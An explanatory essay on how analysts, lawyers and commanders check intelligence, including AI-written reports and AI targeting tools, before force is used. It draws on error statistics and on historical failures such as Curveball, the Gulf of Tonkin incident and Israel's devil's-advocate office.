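# Human checks on AI-generated intelligence before the use of force

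## How intelligence is checked before force is used

Human checks on intelligence are the reviews that analysts, lawyers and commanders carry out before a state uses force based on a factual claim. For example, an analyst may report that a building holds weapons or that a ship is carrying parts for a bomb. Before anyone attacks the building or boards the ship, other people ask whether the report is right, whether the law allows the action and whether the action is worth taking. These reviews are much older than artificial intelligence, and they often failed before AI was involved. Software can now generate the report or propose the target, so reviewers may be checking its output, sometimes using other software.

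Coercive action means a state's use of force or its direct threat of force. Besides bombing, it includes raiding a house, boarding a ship and seizing its cargo. In the spring of 2026, US forces made plans to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had produced with AI (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). But most of the public evidence concerns air strikes by the United States and Israel. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, media attention has centred on the US strikes on Iran, with comparisons to Israel's use of AI in Gaza, although China, Russia, Ukraine and the UK have also brought AI into targeting. Boarding parties and police raid teams work under different rules from bomber crews, but most of the reasoning behind the checks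 applies to all of them.

### One claim, from scraps to a strike

A claim such as "this building is a weapons store" starts as scraps of information. A satellite picture shows trucks in the yard at night, someone on an intercepted phone call mentions a delivery, and an informant says that his cousin saw crates.

The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 2-0 Intelligence* lists, in order, the steps by which US forces turn such raw material into something a commander can use: planning and direction; collection, processing and exploitation; analysis and production; dissemination; and evaluation and feedback, which continues throughout. Planning already shapes the claim, because someone has decided that collectors should look for weapons stores. The collectors can question the material they gather. The officer who handles the informant may know whether he has lied before, and perhaps whether he owes the building's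 owner money. Processing puts the material into a form an analyst can use, for example by translating the call or labelling objects in the picture. At this point a linguist can object that the word on the tape means "stock", not ammunition. Most people at later stages will never hear the tape, so they tend to accept any mistake the linguist misses as fact.

An analyst then weighs the scraps of information against each other and writes an assessment. Once the agency issues it to commanders or policymakers, it is finished intelligence rather than raw information. Colleagues, supervisors and analysts at other agencies can challenge it. How well they can do so depends on the assessment's provenance, the record of which source or process produced each claim. Without a record showing that the word "weapons" rests on the cousin's crates, someone who reads "this building is a weapons store" doesn't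 know to ask about the cousin and can only accept or reject the claim.

An attack is first proposed in the targeting process, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) set out for US forces. Once an officer identifies the building as a possible target, staff open an electronic folder on it and add intelligence, planning and legal material. When the folder meets the command's quality standards, the building becomes a candidate target. The commander may then ask intelligence agencies to vet the facts, and a board validates the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders governing when US forces may open fire. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as schools, hospitals and embassies. If the building is on that list, a commander cannot lawfully authorise a strike on it until someone gets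 it removed from the list.

The air, land and sea components of the force nominate targets, and staff merge the nominations into one ranked list. The joint force commander approves the list, with or without changes, or rejects it. Specialists match a weapon to each target and estimate how much harm the weapon would do to nearby civilians. If they expect more harm than the regional command's criteria allow, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president.

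The claim can still be questioned after that. The unit that flies the mission receives the target material and the reasoning behind the nomination, and its planners can query both. During the mission, crews and controllers must positively identify the target before they engage it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that target intelligence may be wrong even at this stage, and they require forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it is apparent that the target is no longer a lawful military objective. Afterwards, assessors examine the damage and whether the strike had the intended effect, but this is a weak test of the original claim because a destroyed building provides little evidence of what was inside.

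The process described above is for deliberate targets, which planners choose in advance. A dynamic target is one that forces find, or that changes, too late for the normal planning cycle. The same questions must then be answered in far less time, and sometimes by far fewer people. For example, one aircraft with both sensors and weapons can find, identify and strike a target, with much shorter coordination and approval.

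### Approving an action without testing the facts

Verification means testing the factual claim behind an action. Many people handle that claim before a strike, but most of them do not check whether it is true. Legal review and command approval are separate jobs, and a person can do either well without testing the claim.

A US commander's lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews target selection for compliance with the law. To count as a military objective, an object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A weapons store easily meets this test, but the lawyer applies the test to a description of the building. If that description mistakes a bakery for a weapons store, the lawyer can apply the test correctly and the strike will still hit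 a bakery.

The same goes for proportionality, the rule that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. In this case the whole advantage comes from the weapons, so if there are none, any civilian death is excessive. The estimate of civilian harm can't reveal the problem either, because it covers the effects of the blast and who is in range, not whether the reason for the strike is correct.

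Commanders are responsible for weighing the target against their objectives, their other targets and the risks. They usually work from a condensed version of the target folder. Under the 2018 doctrine, targeting staff reduce the folder to a short brief, and planners then give the commander a summary of the recommended plan. This is probably unavoidable when a list runs to hundreds of targets, but it means that a planner, a lawyer and a general can all approve a building as a target when only one person, early on, tested the central fact.

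Approval can still help check facts. A lawyer can ask how the analysts know something, and a commander who has spent a year in the district may recognise that the target is a bakery. People also prepare a file more carefully when a named superior has to sign it and may later answer for it. RUSI's researchers argue that commanders and analysts must remain accountable for mistakes that harm civilians, even where a strike happens without an explicit human decision. Accountability gives people a motive to verify the intelligence, but a signature alone is not evidence that anyone did.

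### Two ways to be wrong

A check can fail by letting a false claim through and leading a state to act on it, or by blocking a true one so that a real threat goes unanswered. Making a check stricter against one error usually makes the other more common.

Suppose, for illustration, that two reviewers each stop 90% of false claims but also reject 10% of true ones, and that they make their mistakes independently. If a strike needs both signatures, only 1% of false claims get through (0.10 × 0.10), but only 81% of true claims do (0.90 × 0.90), so the pair rejects 19% of them. If one signature is enough, 19% of false claims get through and the pair rejects only 1% of true ones. The reviewers judge evidence equally well in both cases, so the difference comes only from the rule for combining their answers. To reduce both errors at once, they need better information or more time with the information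 they have.

Delay also carries risk, because weapons move. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to balance the risk from a time-sensitive target against the potential for friendly fire and collateral damage. Commanders are also told to define in advance the situations, if any, in which destroying the threat immediately matters more than avoiding duplicated effort. This leaves a lot to the commander's judgement, which general doctrine probably can't avoid, since the right balance depends on how much harm each error would do.

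A crude formula makes the dependence clear. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the good that comes from acting on a true claim, and C the harm that comes from acting on a false one. Acting does more good than harm on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which works out as

p > C / (B + C).

If a mistaken strike does nine times as much harm as a correct strike does good, the claim behind it has to be more than 90% likely to be true, compared with more than 50% if the harm and the good are equal. A boarding party can apologise and leave if it is wrong, so it may reasonably act on weaker evidence than a bomber crew.

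There are two serious objections to reasoning this way. Legally, US forces may not intentionally attack a purely civilian object, whatever the expected gain, so even a very large B cannot justify attacking a building that is probably a home. Practically, the formula offers only a choice between acting and not acting, when it is often more sensible to wait an hour and look again.

### Why a second reviewer can add so little

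A doubtful claim usually goes to a second reviewer. This helps more if the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the first.

An independent check is a review whose errors do not come from the data, assumptions or incentives behind the original claim. A shared error is a mistake in both the claim and its check that comes from a common source. Two analysts at separate agencies who read the same mistranslated phone call will share its error. Two officers who both know that the general wants the target list finished by evening also share a source of error. A colleague in the same office who has a new photograph of the target building may be a more independent check than an analyst at another agency who read the same translation.

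As a hypothetical example, suppose two reviewers each pass 10% of false claims. If their mistakes are independent, they both pass the same false claim 1% of the time. Now suppose that 30% of each reviewer's misses come from a shared error. Both reviewers then pass 3% of false claims (0.3 × 0.10) because of that error. If their remaining misses are independent, they both pass about another 0.5% ((0.7 × 0.10)²). The total is about 3.5% of false claims, three and a half times as many as if all their mistakes were independent.

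Adding a third reviewer, with the same 10% miss rate and open to the same shared error, gives these results:

| Share of each reviewer's misses that come from a shared error | False claims that pass two reviewers | False claims that pass three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

If the reviewers share no errors, the third cuts failures tenfold. If 30% of their errors are shared, the third barely helps and each additional one helps even less, because no number of similar reviewers can push the failure rate below 3%. A weaker reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's helps more than a skilled colleague who reads the same file. Even if the weaker reviewer passes 30% of false claims, the two together pass only 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%.

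The 30% figure is illustrative. The actual size of the shared part has to be measured and surely differs from case to case. One recent strike suggests how a shared error can arise. RUSI's researchers write that the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 civilians, appears to have resulted from faulty historical data. They attribute this to a human lack of diligence in the target intelligence cycle, not to a machine error. An out-of-date database entry is dangerous partly because so many people use the database to check other information.

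### Rare cargo and accurate tests

Accurate tests can also mislead when people are looking for something rare. Suppose that 1 ship in 10,000 carries illicit cargo, and that analysts have a test that flags 99% of the guilty ships (its sensitivity) and 1% of the innocent ones (its false-alarm rate). Only about 1 in 100 flagged ships would be guilty, though most people would guess that a flagged ship is almost certainly guilty.

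If the test is run on a million ships, 100 of which carry illicit cargo, it flags 99 of those 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 ships. Analysts then have 10,098 flagged ships, of which just under 1% carry illicit cargo. Greater sensitivity would hardly change that share, since the test already catches nearly every ship with illicit cargo. The share is low because the ships without illicit cargo are so numerous that even a 1% false alarm rate produces thousands of false alarms.

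The flag is still useful. It raises the chance of guilt about a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 100, which is a very good reason to look harder at a ship. But by the formula above, boarding at 1% makes sense only if stopping a guilty ship does about a hundred times as much good as boarding an innocent one does harm. Someone could argue that this is true of parts for a nuclear weapon. The natural reply is to run another test before boarding.

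The value of a second test depends on the base rate and on whether the two tests err independently. If all the flagged ships go through a second test with the same accuracy, and the errors are independent, about 98 guilty ships and 100 innocent ones are flagged twice, so a twice-flagged ship is guilty about half the time. If 30% of the false alarms come from a shared error, such as wrong cargo codes in a shipping register, about 3,050 innocent ships are flagged twice, and a twice-flagged ship is guilty only about 3% of the time. The evidence looks the same on paper in both cases, with two positive results from two accurate tests.

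The starting rate matters just as much. If analysts test only ships they already have good reason to suspect, and 1 in 10 of those is guilty, then a ship flagged once by the same test is guilty about 92% of the time. Analysts who follow up a solid tip are often in roughly this position, so it would be a mistake to treat all their findings as 1% cases. But the tip has to be independent of the test, because if it came from the same register that the test uses, the analysts have counted one piece of evidence twice.

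### Where AI enters the path

AI has two roles in this process. It can write or summarise intelligence near the start, when raw information is turned into a report. It can also propose or rank targets at the stage when someone suggests an attack.

The software that does the writing is mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, introduced GenAI.mil, a platform on which military personnel can do research, format documents and analyse video or imagery, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. A hallucination reads as fluently and confidently as a true statement, so a reader has to check the sources to catch it. A source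 told CNN that such errors have turned up across the US intelligence community since these tools became common, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

AI used for targeting is usually a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. The US military's best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources on one screen. Separate tools do separate tasks, such as fusing intelligence, spotting and tracking objects, ranking courses of action, matching weapons to targets, estimating collateral damage and assessing the strike afterwards. RUSI cautions against imagining a single machine that takes in raw data and delivers an approved target. Some of these tasks help to produce the claim and others help to check it,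 so one faulty data feed could reach both. RUSI describes the degree of human oversight over these functions in the Iran war as unclear.

People can rely on such systems more than their accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias, or less than it warrants, which is called algorithm aversion. An operator with automation bias will tend to act on the machine's false alarms, and may overlook a threat because the machine did not flag it. An operator with algorithm aversion dismisses correct warnings along with false ones.

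Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* combines these pieces in a fictional story, though Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, maintains that advanced militaries already use the technology in it. An algorithm scanning satellite images flags a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text. Software intercepts the text and translates part of it as "launching soon". The analyst on shift can't read the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The decision-support system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, enough to classify him as a member of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes machine-translated social media posts, his online contacts and phone calls, and camera sightings near a base. The analyst reviews part of it, skips the rest and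 confirms the score. The system writes an intelligence report, and the unit's command quickly approves a surveillance drone.

The story is an argument by opponents of this use of AI, and it can't show how often such cases happen, but it fairly illustrates how false alarms could add up. Software that scores every resident of a town has the same problem as the analysts who test a million ships. Most of the people it scores are innocent, so even a small false-alarm rate produces a long list of innocent suspects. The text message and the social media posts may not be independent evidence, because both depend on machine translation and could share its mistakes. The officers who approve the next step read a report that the same system wrote, so a mistranslation that the analyst missed would reach them as plain prose in their own language.

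## Checking sources and reasoning inside intelligence agencies

Analysts dealt with mistranslated messages and second-hand stories long before software wrote any of their reports, and agencies have routines for catching both. The officers who recruit or question an informant should find out whether he is reliable. Analysts cite their sources and state how sure they are. Supervisors read the draft, and other agencies comment on it. Anyone who still disagrees can ask to record a dissent or complain to an ombuds, an official who hears complaints in confidence.

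The United States sets out most of these routines in two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies. *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203) covers reasoning, and *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) covers citation. Earlier versions of both appeared in 2007, after a major intelligence failure over Iraq. The current texts date from January 2015, although ODNI has since amended Directive 203 to make the ombuds more independent and to require annual training.

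### Curveball and the failure to check a source

In October 2002, as the United States prepared for war, its intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. They wrongly concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them. A presidential panel, the WMD Commission (often called the Robb-Silberman Commission), explained the errors in a March 2005 report. According to its *Case Study* of Iraq, virtually all the information on the mobile facilities came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

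Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, handled Curveball. The Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that gathered information from people, was responsible for vetting him for the Americans. It never tried to validate his reporting, according to commission findings quoted by the website 911plus. The DIA did press the Germans for access to him, according to a commission footnote quoted in WordDisk's *Iraq Intelligence Commission*. The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a 'Curveball'* reports that the CIA gained access only in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and then rejected his story.

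Doubts about Curveball arose well before then. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, his German handlers described his information as vague, mostly second-hand and impossible to confirm, and said they had told the Americans so. They gave that account in 2005, when they had good reason to distance themselves from him. But the commission also found early warning signs, which analysts discounted because the signs pointed more to instability than to lying.

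Later warnings reached senior CIA officials but went no further. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* describes several of them, drawing on the commission's report. One CIA officer said that James Pavitt, who ran the agency's human intelligence operations, told her that analysts should make the judgements about Curveball. Another recalled warning the deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator, and said McLaughlin replied that he hoped it wasn't true. Around midnight before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations, an officer warned CIA Director George Tenet by phone. Tenet reportedly answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted.

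McLaughlin and Tenet told the commission that they did not recall these warnings. Pavitt said he knew of problems in handling Curveball but did not know that the biological weapons assessment depended mainly on this source. Powell never heard the doubts, although he was trying to remove questionable material from his speech at the time.

Admitting the mistake afterwards was also hard. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a CIA weapons analyst working in Iraq in 2003 reported serious doubts about Curveball's claims, but the agency was reluctant to call Curveball a fabricator because of how this would look to its leaders and to policymakers.

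The agencies did run a limited test of Curveball's account. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* reports, citing the commission, that American contractors built a replica of the mobile laboratory he had described and found that "it works". This showed that someone could build such a laboratory, but it was not evidence that Iraq had, since a competent liar would also describe a machine that works.

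In a simpler failure, the DIA circulated a report from another informant and later officially discredited him as a fabricator. His information still went into the October 2002 estimate, and then into Powell's speech almost a year after the agency had discredited him. The commission blamed this on the lack of any uniform rule for recalling reports from a bad source.

Directive 206 would help with part of this. Analysts must give each source an unambiguous identifier, so an agency that discovers a fabricator can look for the reports that cite him. They should also describe each source's access, motives and possible bias. But for secret sources, they must take the description from the collector's report and explain any substantial change. If the collector never checked the informant, the analyst can follow every citation rule and still pass on an empty description.

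### When one source looks like several

Circular reporting happens when information from one source reaches a reader by several routes and seems to confirm itself. For example, one agency may summarise an informant's story, and another may cite both the summary and the original. The WMD Commission found a version of this in the President's Daily Brief, the short set of intelligence articles the president receives each morning. Repeated articles on one topic seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source.

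Mistaking repeated reports for independent ones can greatly inflate a reader's confidence. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and an informant's report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 80%, and three independent reports raise it to over 98%. If all three repeat the same informant's story, the probability stays at about 80%, even if different agencies issued them.

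Agreement between countries can mislead in the same way. The commission acknowledged that other major intelligence services also thought Iraq had banned weapons. But allied services share information, and when they rely on the same informant, their agreement adds little evidence.

ODNI's main defence is to have analysts cite the "most original source" that is suitable for analysis, instead of the summary they read. It also strongly encourages a short statement on the sources as a whole, covering which matter most and which meaningfully corroborate each other. A reader told that three reports go back to one informant can discount two of them. Secrecy makes this harder because analysts may leave out parts of a citation to keep its classification down. A reader may then need access to another system to discover that two sources are the same person.

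### The Gulf of Tonkin and the missing originals

Citations help only if someone can go back to the original and understand it. On 4 August 1964, President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam after two American destroyers reported an attack that never took place. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, supplied what his administration treated as the main proof. NSA historian Robert Hanyok reconstructed the episode from 122 intelligence products in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* (2001).

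North Vietnamese boats really had attacked one of the destroyers, the Maddox, on 2 August. Two days later a US Marine listening station at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, intercepted part of a message and warned of an operation against the American ships. The message named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase that the Marines took to mean "military operations" can also mean a long journey. A Navy station in the Philippines read the same message as an instruction about refuelling, but the Navy gave its version a lower priority and issued it about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting.

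That night the Maddox and the Turner Joy opened fire on radar contacts. At almost the same moment, Phu Bai reported that two damaged torpedo boats were about to be towed away for repair. It had earlier named one of them as a likely attacker. The commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, soon had doubts about the attack. His officers realised that the "torpedoes" on their sonar were probably the noise of their own ships turning, and Navy pilots overhead had seen no enemy boats. Herrick suggested a search for wreckage in the morning.

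Johnson had approved a strike by 2 p.m. in Washington, but he wanted confirmation. At 2.33 p.m. the NSA issued a translation in which North Vietnamese forces appeared to report that they had shot down two planes and "sacrificed two ships". Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff met just before 5 p.m. and settled on five reasons to believe the attack had happened, two of which came from this one translation.

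Hanyok found several faults in it. The Navy station had translated the key phrase as two "comrades", not two ships. The NSA had joined two separate messages into one. The first was ready for transmission barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Someone had to write and encrypt it by hand, so work on it must have begun at or near the start of the supposed battle. That message probably described losses from 2 August. The NSA left the times of transmission and interception off its translation, so readers in Washington could not have noticed the problem.

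The evidence was also circular. The Marines' warning led the crews to expect an attack, and the crews then reported one. NSA analysts were unsure which battle the intercepted message described, but decided that it must be the new one because the times matched. Hanyok calls this an analytic "coin toss". Officials then used the message to confirm the crews' reports. Each step seemed to add evidence, but the analysts would hardly have read the message that way without those reports.

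Over the next few days the NSA issued summaries that quoted fragments of intercepts without the required notes citing the original reports. One stated that "Khoai had met the enemy". Khoai was apparently a North Vietnamese squadron commander. In the Navy's translation, the original was an order about what to do *when* they met the enemy. A chronology that the NSA compiled in October used only 6 of the 59 relevant intelligence products and left out those showing that the North Vietnamese had spent the night salvaging damaged boats. Reviews by Navy commands and a Defense Department team repeated the error, concluding that the attack was real.

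The NSA's director of policy, Louis Giles, disputes part of this account. In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), he accepts that there was no attack and that analysts merged two messages, but denies that the NSA withheld anything. He argues that it distributed all its intercepts to the CIA, the DIA and the Joint Chiefs, that the October chronology was an internal history, and that Johnson knew about the doubt over "comrades". Hanyok replies in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006) that Giles cited no sources, and that the NSA's summary of 6 August presented the intercepts as "further confirmation" of North Vietnamese involvement.

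Giles is right about the word, since Johnson's memoirs mention its ambiguity. But Johnson could have known that one word was uncertain without knowing that the translation combined two messages or that its timing made little sense. Someone had to compare the translation with the Navy's versions to find those problems, and needed the Vietnamese text to settle the wording. Giles quotes an NSA manager who said that officials wanted to analyze the intercepts themselves, but does not show that any official made this comparison before the strike.

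The same thing nearly happened again in September, when two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts. Planners prepared a strike, but this time the Joint Chiefs ordered the kind of daylight search that Herrick had asked for in August. The searchers found neither debris nor oil, and Johnson did not retaliate, though politics may have played a part in his decision.

Today's sourcing rules let an agency issue a report without full sourcing when a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation makes it impractical, as long as the agency adds the sources within 30 days. This exception is reasonable because a commander under attack cannot wait for full sourcing. But the August strike aircraft took off about 13 hours after the destroyers opened fire, so in a similar case now, the agency could add the sources four weeks after the strike.

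### Layering and the aluminium tubes

Layering occurs when analysts treat one uncertain judgement as the premise of the next. Each step can look reasonable while the conclusion becomes much weaker than it appears. Suppose analysts think it 70% likely that a country has restarted a weapons programme, and 70% likely, if so, that a particular factory belongs to it. The factory can belong to the restarted programme only if there is one, so the probability that it does is 0.70 × 0.70, or 49%, but an analyst who takes the restart for granted will report 70%.

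American analysts became much more likely to believe in a nonexistent Iraqi weapons programme after missing a real one. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had seen no coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been far closer than almost anyone expected. The WMD Commission considered it reasonable for analysts to suspect afterwards that Iraq was hiding weapons again. Over time, though, analysts began to presume that it was, and to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have such weapons.

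They then used the presumption to interpret new evidence. Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes, and most US agencies judged that it wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They reasoned that the tubes could work in a centrifuge and that Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear programme. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. After the war, investigators concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

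Analysts can test such reasoning simply by asking how much more likely each piece of evidence would be under one explanation than under the other. Iraq would have claimed that the tubes were for rockets whether or not this was true, so the claim was nearly worthless as evidence. The matching dimensions were more informative because they were much more likely if the tubes were for rockets. The analysts effectively set the dimensions aside and treated the claim as a sign of deception, so almost nothing could have counted against their theory.

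Some agencies disagreed with the majority, so the estimate attributed the nuclear judgement, and the "compelling evidence" of the tubes, to "most agencies". Readers could learn from that phrase that a majority agreed, but not whether the minority knew more about rockets or centrifuges. The estimate recorded the technical objection as a minority position and gave the main judgement with "moderate confidence". The president's daily articles had even less room for the objection. The commission found that the articles were too short to express much doubt and that their headlines had no room for any.

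Directive 203 addresses many of these faults directly. Analysts must separate what their sources reported from what they themselves assume, and explain how the judgement would change if an important assumption were wrong. They must assess plausible alternatives, and should name evidence that would change their minds. Devil's advocates and red teams are more formal ways of doing the same thing. Analysts must also express probability in standard terms:

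| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale the factory in the example has a "roughly even chance" of belonging to the programme, though a careless analyst would call it "likely". The bands are still wide for a decision about force. If a mistaken strike would do so much harm that a commander needs a probability above 90%, he would have to ask the analyst for a number, because "very likely" includes probabilities both above and below 90%.

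Probability is also different from confidence, which describes how well supported a judgement is. An analyst might think a building is likely to be a weapons store but have low confidence because the evidence all comes from one informant. ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers confuse them. Low confidence is often a reason for a commander to look again before acting, since new information could easily change the estimate.

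### Disagreement and complaint

Coordination between agencies can expose errors that one office would miss. In 1964, the Navy's reading of the refuelling message might have done so. Under Directive 203, analysts should consider significant differences between agencies and tell readers about them. Coordination works only if the agencies take part. In 2025 the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the ODNI group that combines the agencies' views, according to unnamed officials in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*. One official said the CIA had since resumed work on some of the assessments. A CIA spokeswoman said the agency "participates fully".

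An analyst who believes a report is biased or badly reasoned can go to an ombuds. Analysts outside ODNI must normally use their own agency's procedures first, but they can go directly to ODNI's ombuds if they think those procedures won't keep their names confidential. The ombuds can counsel them, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries. But the directive doesn't give the ombuds power to withdraw a report or delay an operation, so the process is better suited to long disputes about standards than to last-minute warnings before a speech or a strike.

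People also have to be willing to object. Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence in 1964, later recalled that he and his colleagues knew the reports from the Gulf of Tonkin were bad but also knew that Johnson disliked uncertainty. Hanyok found that NSA analysts' doubts either never came up in Defense Department briefings or came up only in weakened form. He rejects the idea that officials pressured the NSA into giving a particular answer. The analysts and managers believed the attack had happened, and they explained away the evidence against it.

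The WMD Commission reached a similar conclusion about Iraq. Analysts universally told it that political pressure had never made them change a judgement, and it blamed poor collection and analysis. Their testimony is useful evidence, but people do not always know what influenced them, and an analyst who expects a doubt to be unwelcome may never raise it. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst and White House official, argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that firings and revoked security clearances are now teaching intelligence officers that only silence will protect their jobs. If she is right, the formal channels for dissent could remain in place while fewer people use them.

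### Following the standards and being right

There is little public evidence on whether the directives have made intelligence more accurate. ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished reports from across the agencies, and each agency runs its own reviews. The reviewers judge reports against the tradecraft standards, so they can measure compliance, such as whether analysts describe their sources and consider alternatives more often than before. Accuracy is one of the nine standards in Directive 203, but the directive includes no method for comparing past judgements with what happened.

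A dispute in February 2026 showed how much a report's compliance with standards can differ from its accuracy. CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports for failing standards of tradecraft and political independence, according to Lyngaas (2026), in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*. The president's advisory board had selected them from hundreds of reports, and an internal review agreed. A former senior intelligence officer who read the three published reports found clear judgements and proper citations, and argued in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that the CIA had not made its case. Experienced people applied similar standards to the same reports and disagreed about bias and method, not about whether events had proved the reports wrong.

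Defenders of this approach can reply that accuracy is very hard to score. The truth may stay secret for decades. A warning can lead a government to prevent the predicted event, which makes a good forecast look wrong. A single wrong forecast also proves little, because events that analysts call "likely" should fail to happen at least a fifth of the time. Investigators could score the Iraq estimate only because the United States had invaded the country and could search it.

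These are good reasons not to judge an analyst on one report, but they don't rule out scoring many reports together. If an agency collected 100 resolved judgements that its analysts had called "likely", between 55 and 80 should have turned out true. A result of 40 would show overconfidence, even if every report had cited its sources properly. Reviewers would still have to guard against analysts who improve their scores by sticking to easy questions, though Directive 203 already tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. Claims about targets would be among the hardest to include, since a strike often destroys the evidence needed to check them.

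## Devil's advocates, red teams and rival analysts

Scoring old judgements may improve an agency over several years, but it doesn't help a commander who has to decide this week. Agencies therefore also assign someone to disagree before a decision. According to Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, the Catholic Church did this in the late sixteenth century, when Pope Sixtus V created the devil's advocate to collect the arguments against making a candidate a saint.

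Intelligence agencies have tried several ways to question their own analysis. A standing devil's-advocate office challenges assessments continuously, while a red team often forms to attack one judgement or plan and then disbands. A competing team writes its own full assessment from the same evidence as the regular analysts. Structured techniques need no extra people. In analysis of competing hypotheses, for example, an analyst lists several explanations and tests each against the evidence.

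| Design | Evidence the dissenters see | Who receives their work |
|---|---|---|
| Standing office (Israel's review department) | Analysts' assessments and the material behind them, though a small staff can read only part of it | The head of military intelligence, and sometimes political leaders |
| Red team (CIA, 2007) | All the available intelligence on one suspected reactor | The CIA director |
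| Competing team (Team B, 1976) | A classified library, with more material on request | The director of central intelligence and a presidential advisory board |
| Competing hypotheses | Whatever the analyst already has | The analyst's supervisor and readers |

None of these dissenters can stop an operation. They can only persuade someone who can.

Devil's advocates, red teams and rival analysts have also had two different jobs. In 1973 and 2023 Israel missed warnings of an imminent attack, so a useful dissenter would have made officials more alarmed. In 2007 and 2011 American officials were testing whether they had grounds to act themselves, and a dissenter would have helped by looking for reasons to doubt the intelligence.

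### Israel's standing office

When Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders were relying on a single assessment from military intelligence. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, disagreed with it but had no seat in the main forum on security problems, according to INSS, an Israeli research institute. Leaders also did not receive critical reports in raw form. American agencies also erred, jointly judging two days before the war that major hostilities were "unlikely for the immediate future".

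In 1974, after an official inquiry, Israeli military intelligence set up a department to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches, as Al Majalla recounts. The department is nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite turned out to be true".

Three Israeli authors with access to internal documents published a history of the department, Maarachot's *פרקליט השטן*, in 2023. According to *Intelligence Supervision*, an INSS review of the book, they think the department works better the more the head of military intelligence trusts its chief. The department exists to unsettle the analysts, but it also needs them to keep it involved in their discussions. It doesn't always know everything they know, and as the amount of information grows, a small staff can check less and less of it. In the book, Colonel Shlomo Kashi recalls that the staff were much better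 at analysis than at persuasion, and that opponents used the fact that their views rested on conjecture against them.

The book argues against judging the department by how often it is right, because if it were more accurate than the research units, the army should simply replace them with it. That is a fair point, but when an office always objects, its dissents don't help the official who receives them tell which assessment is wrong.

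Suppose military intelligence issues 100 major assessments and 5 are wrong. If the office objects to all of them, a challenged assessment still has only a 5% chance of being wrong. If it instead objects to 80% of the wrong assessments and 20% of the right ones, it raises 23 objections, 4 of which (17%) are correct. Officials would still be right to reject most of them, but each would deserve careful review.

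By October 2023 the office was weaker than its founders had intended. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that the army had cut the office's staff and lowered its commander's rank, and he thinks the office had lost its relevance. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* puts its staff at a handful of people.

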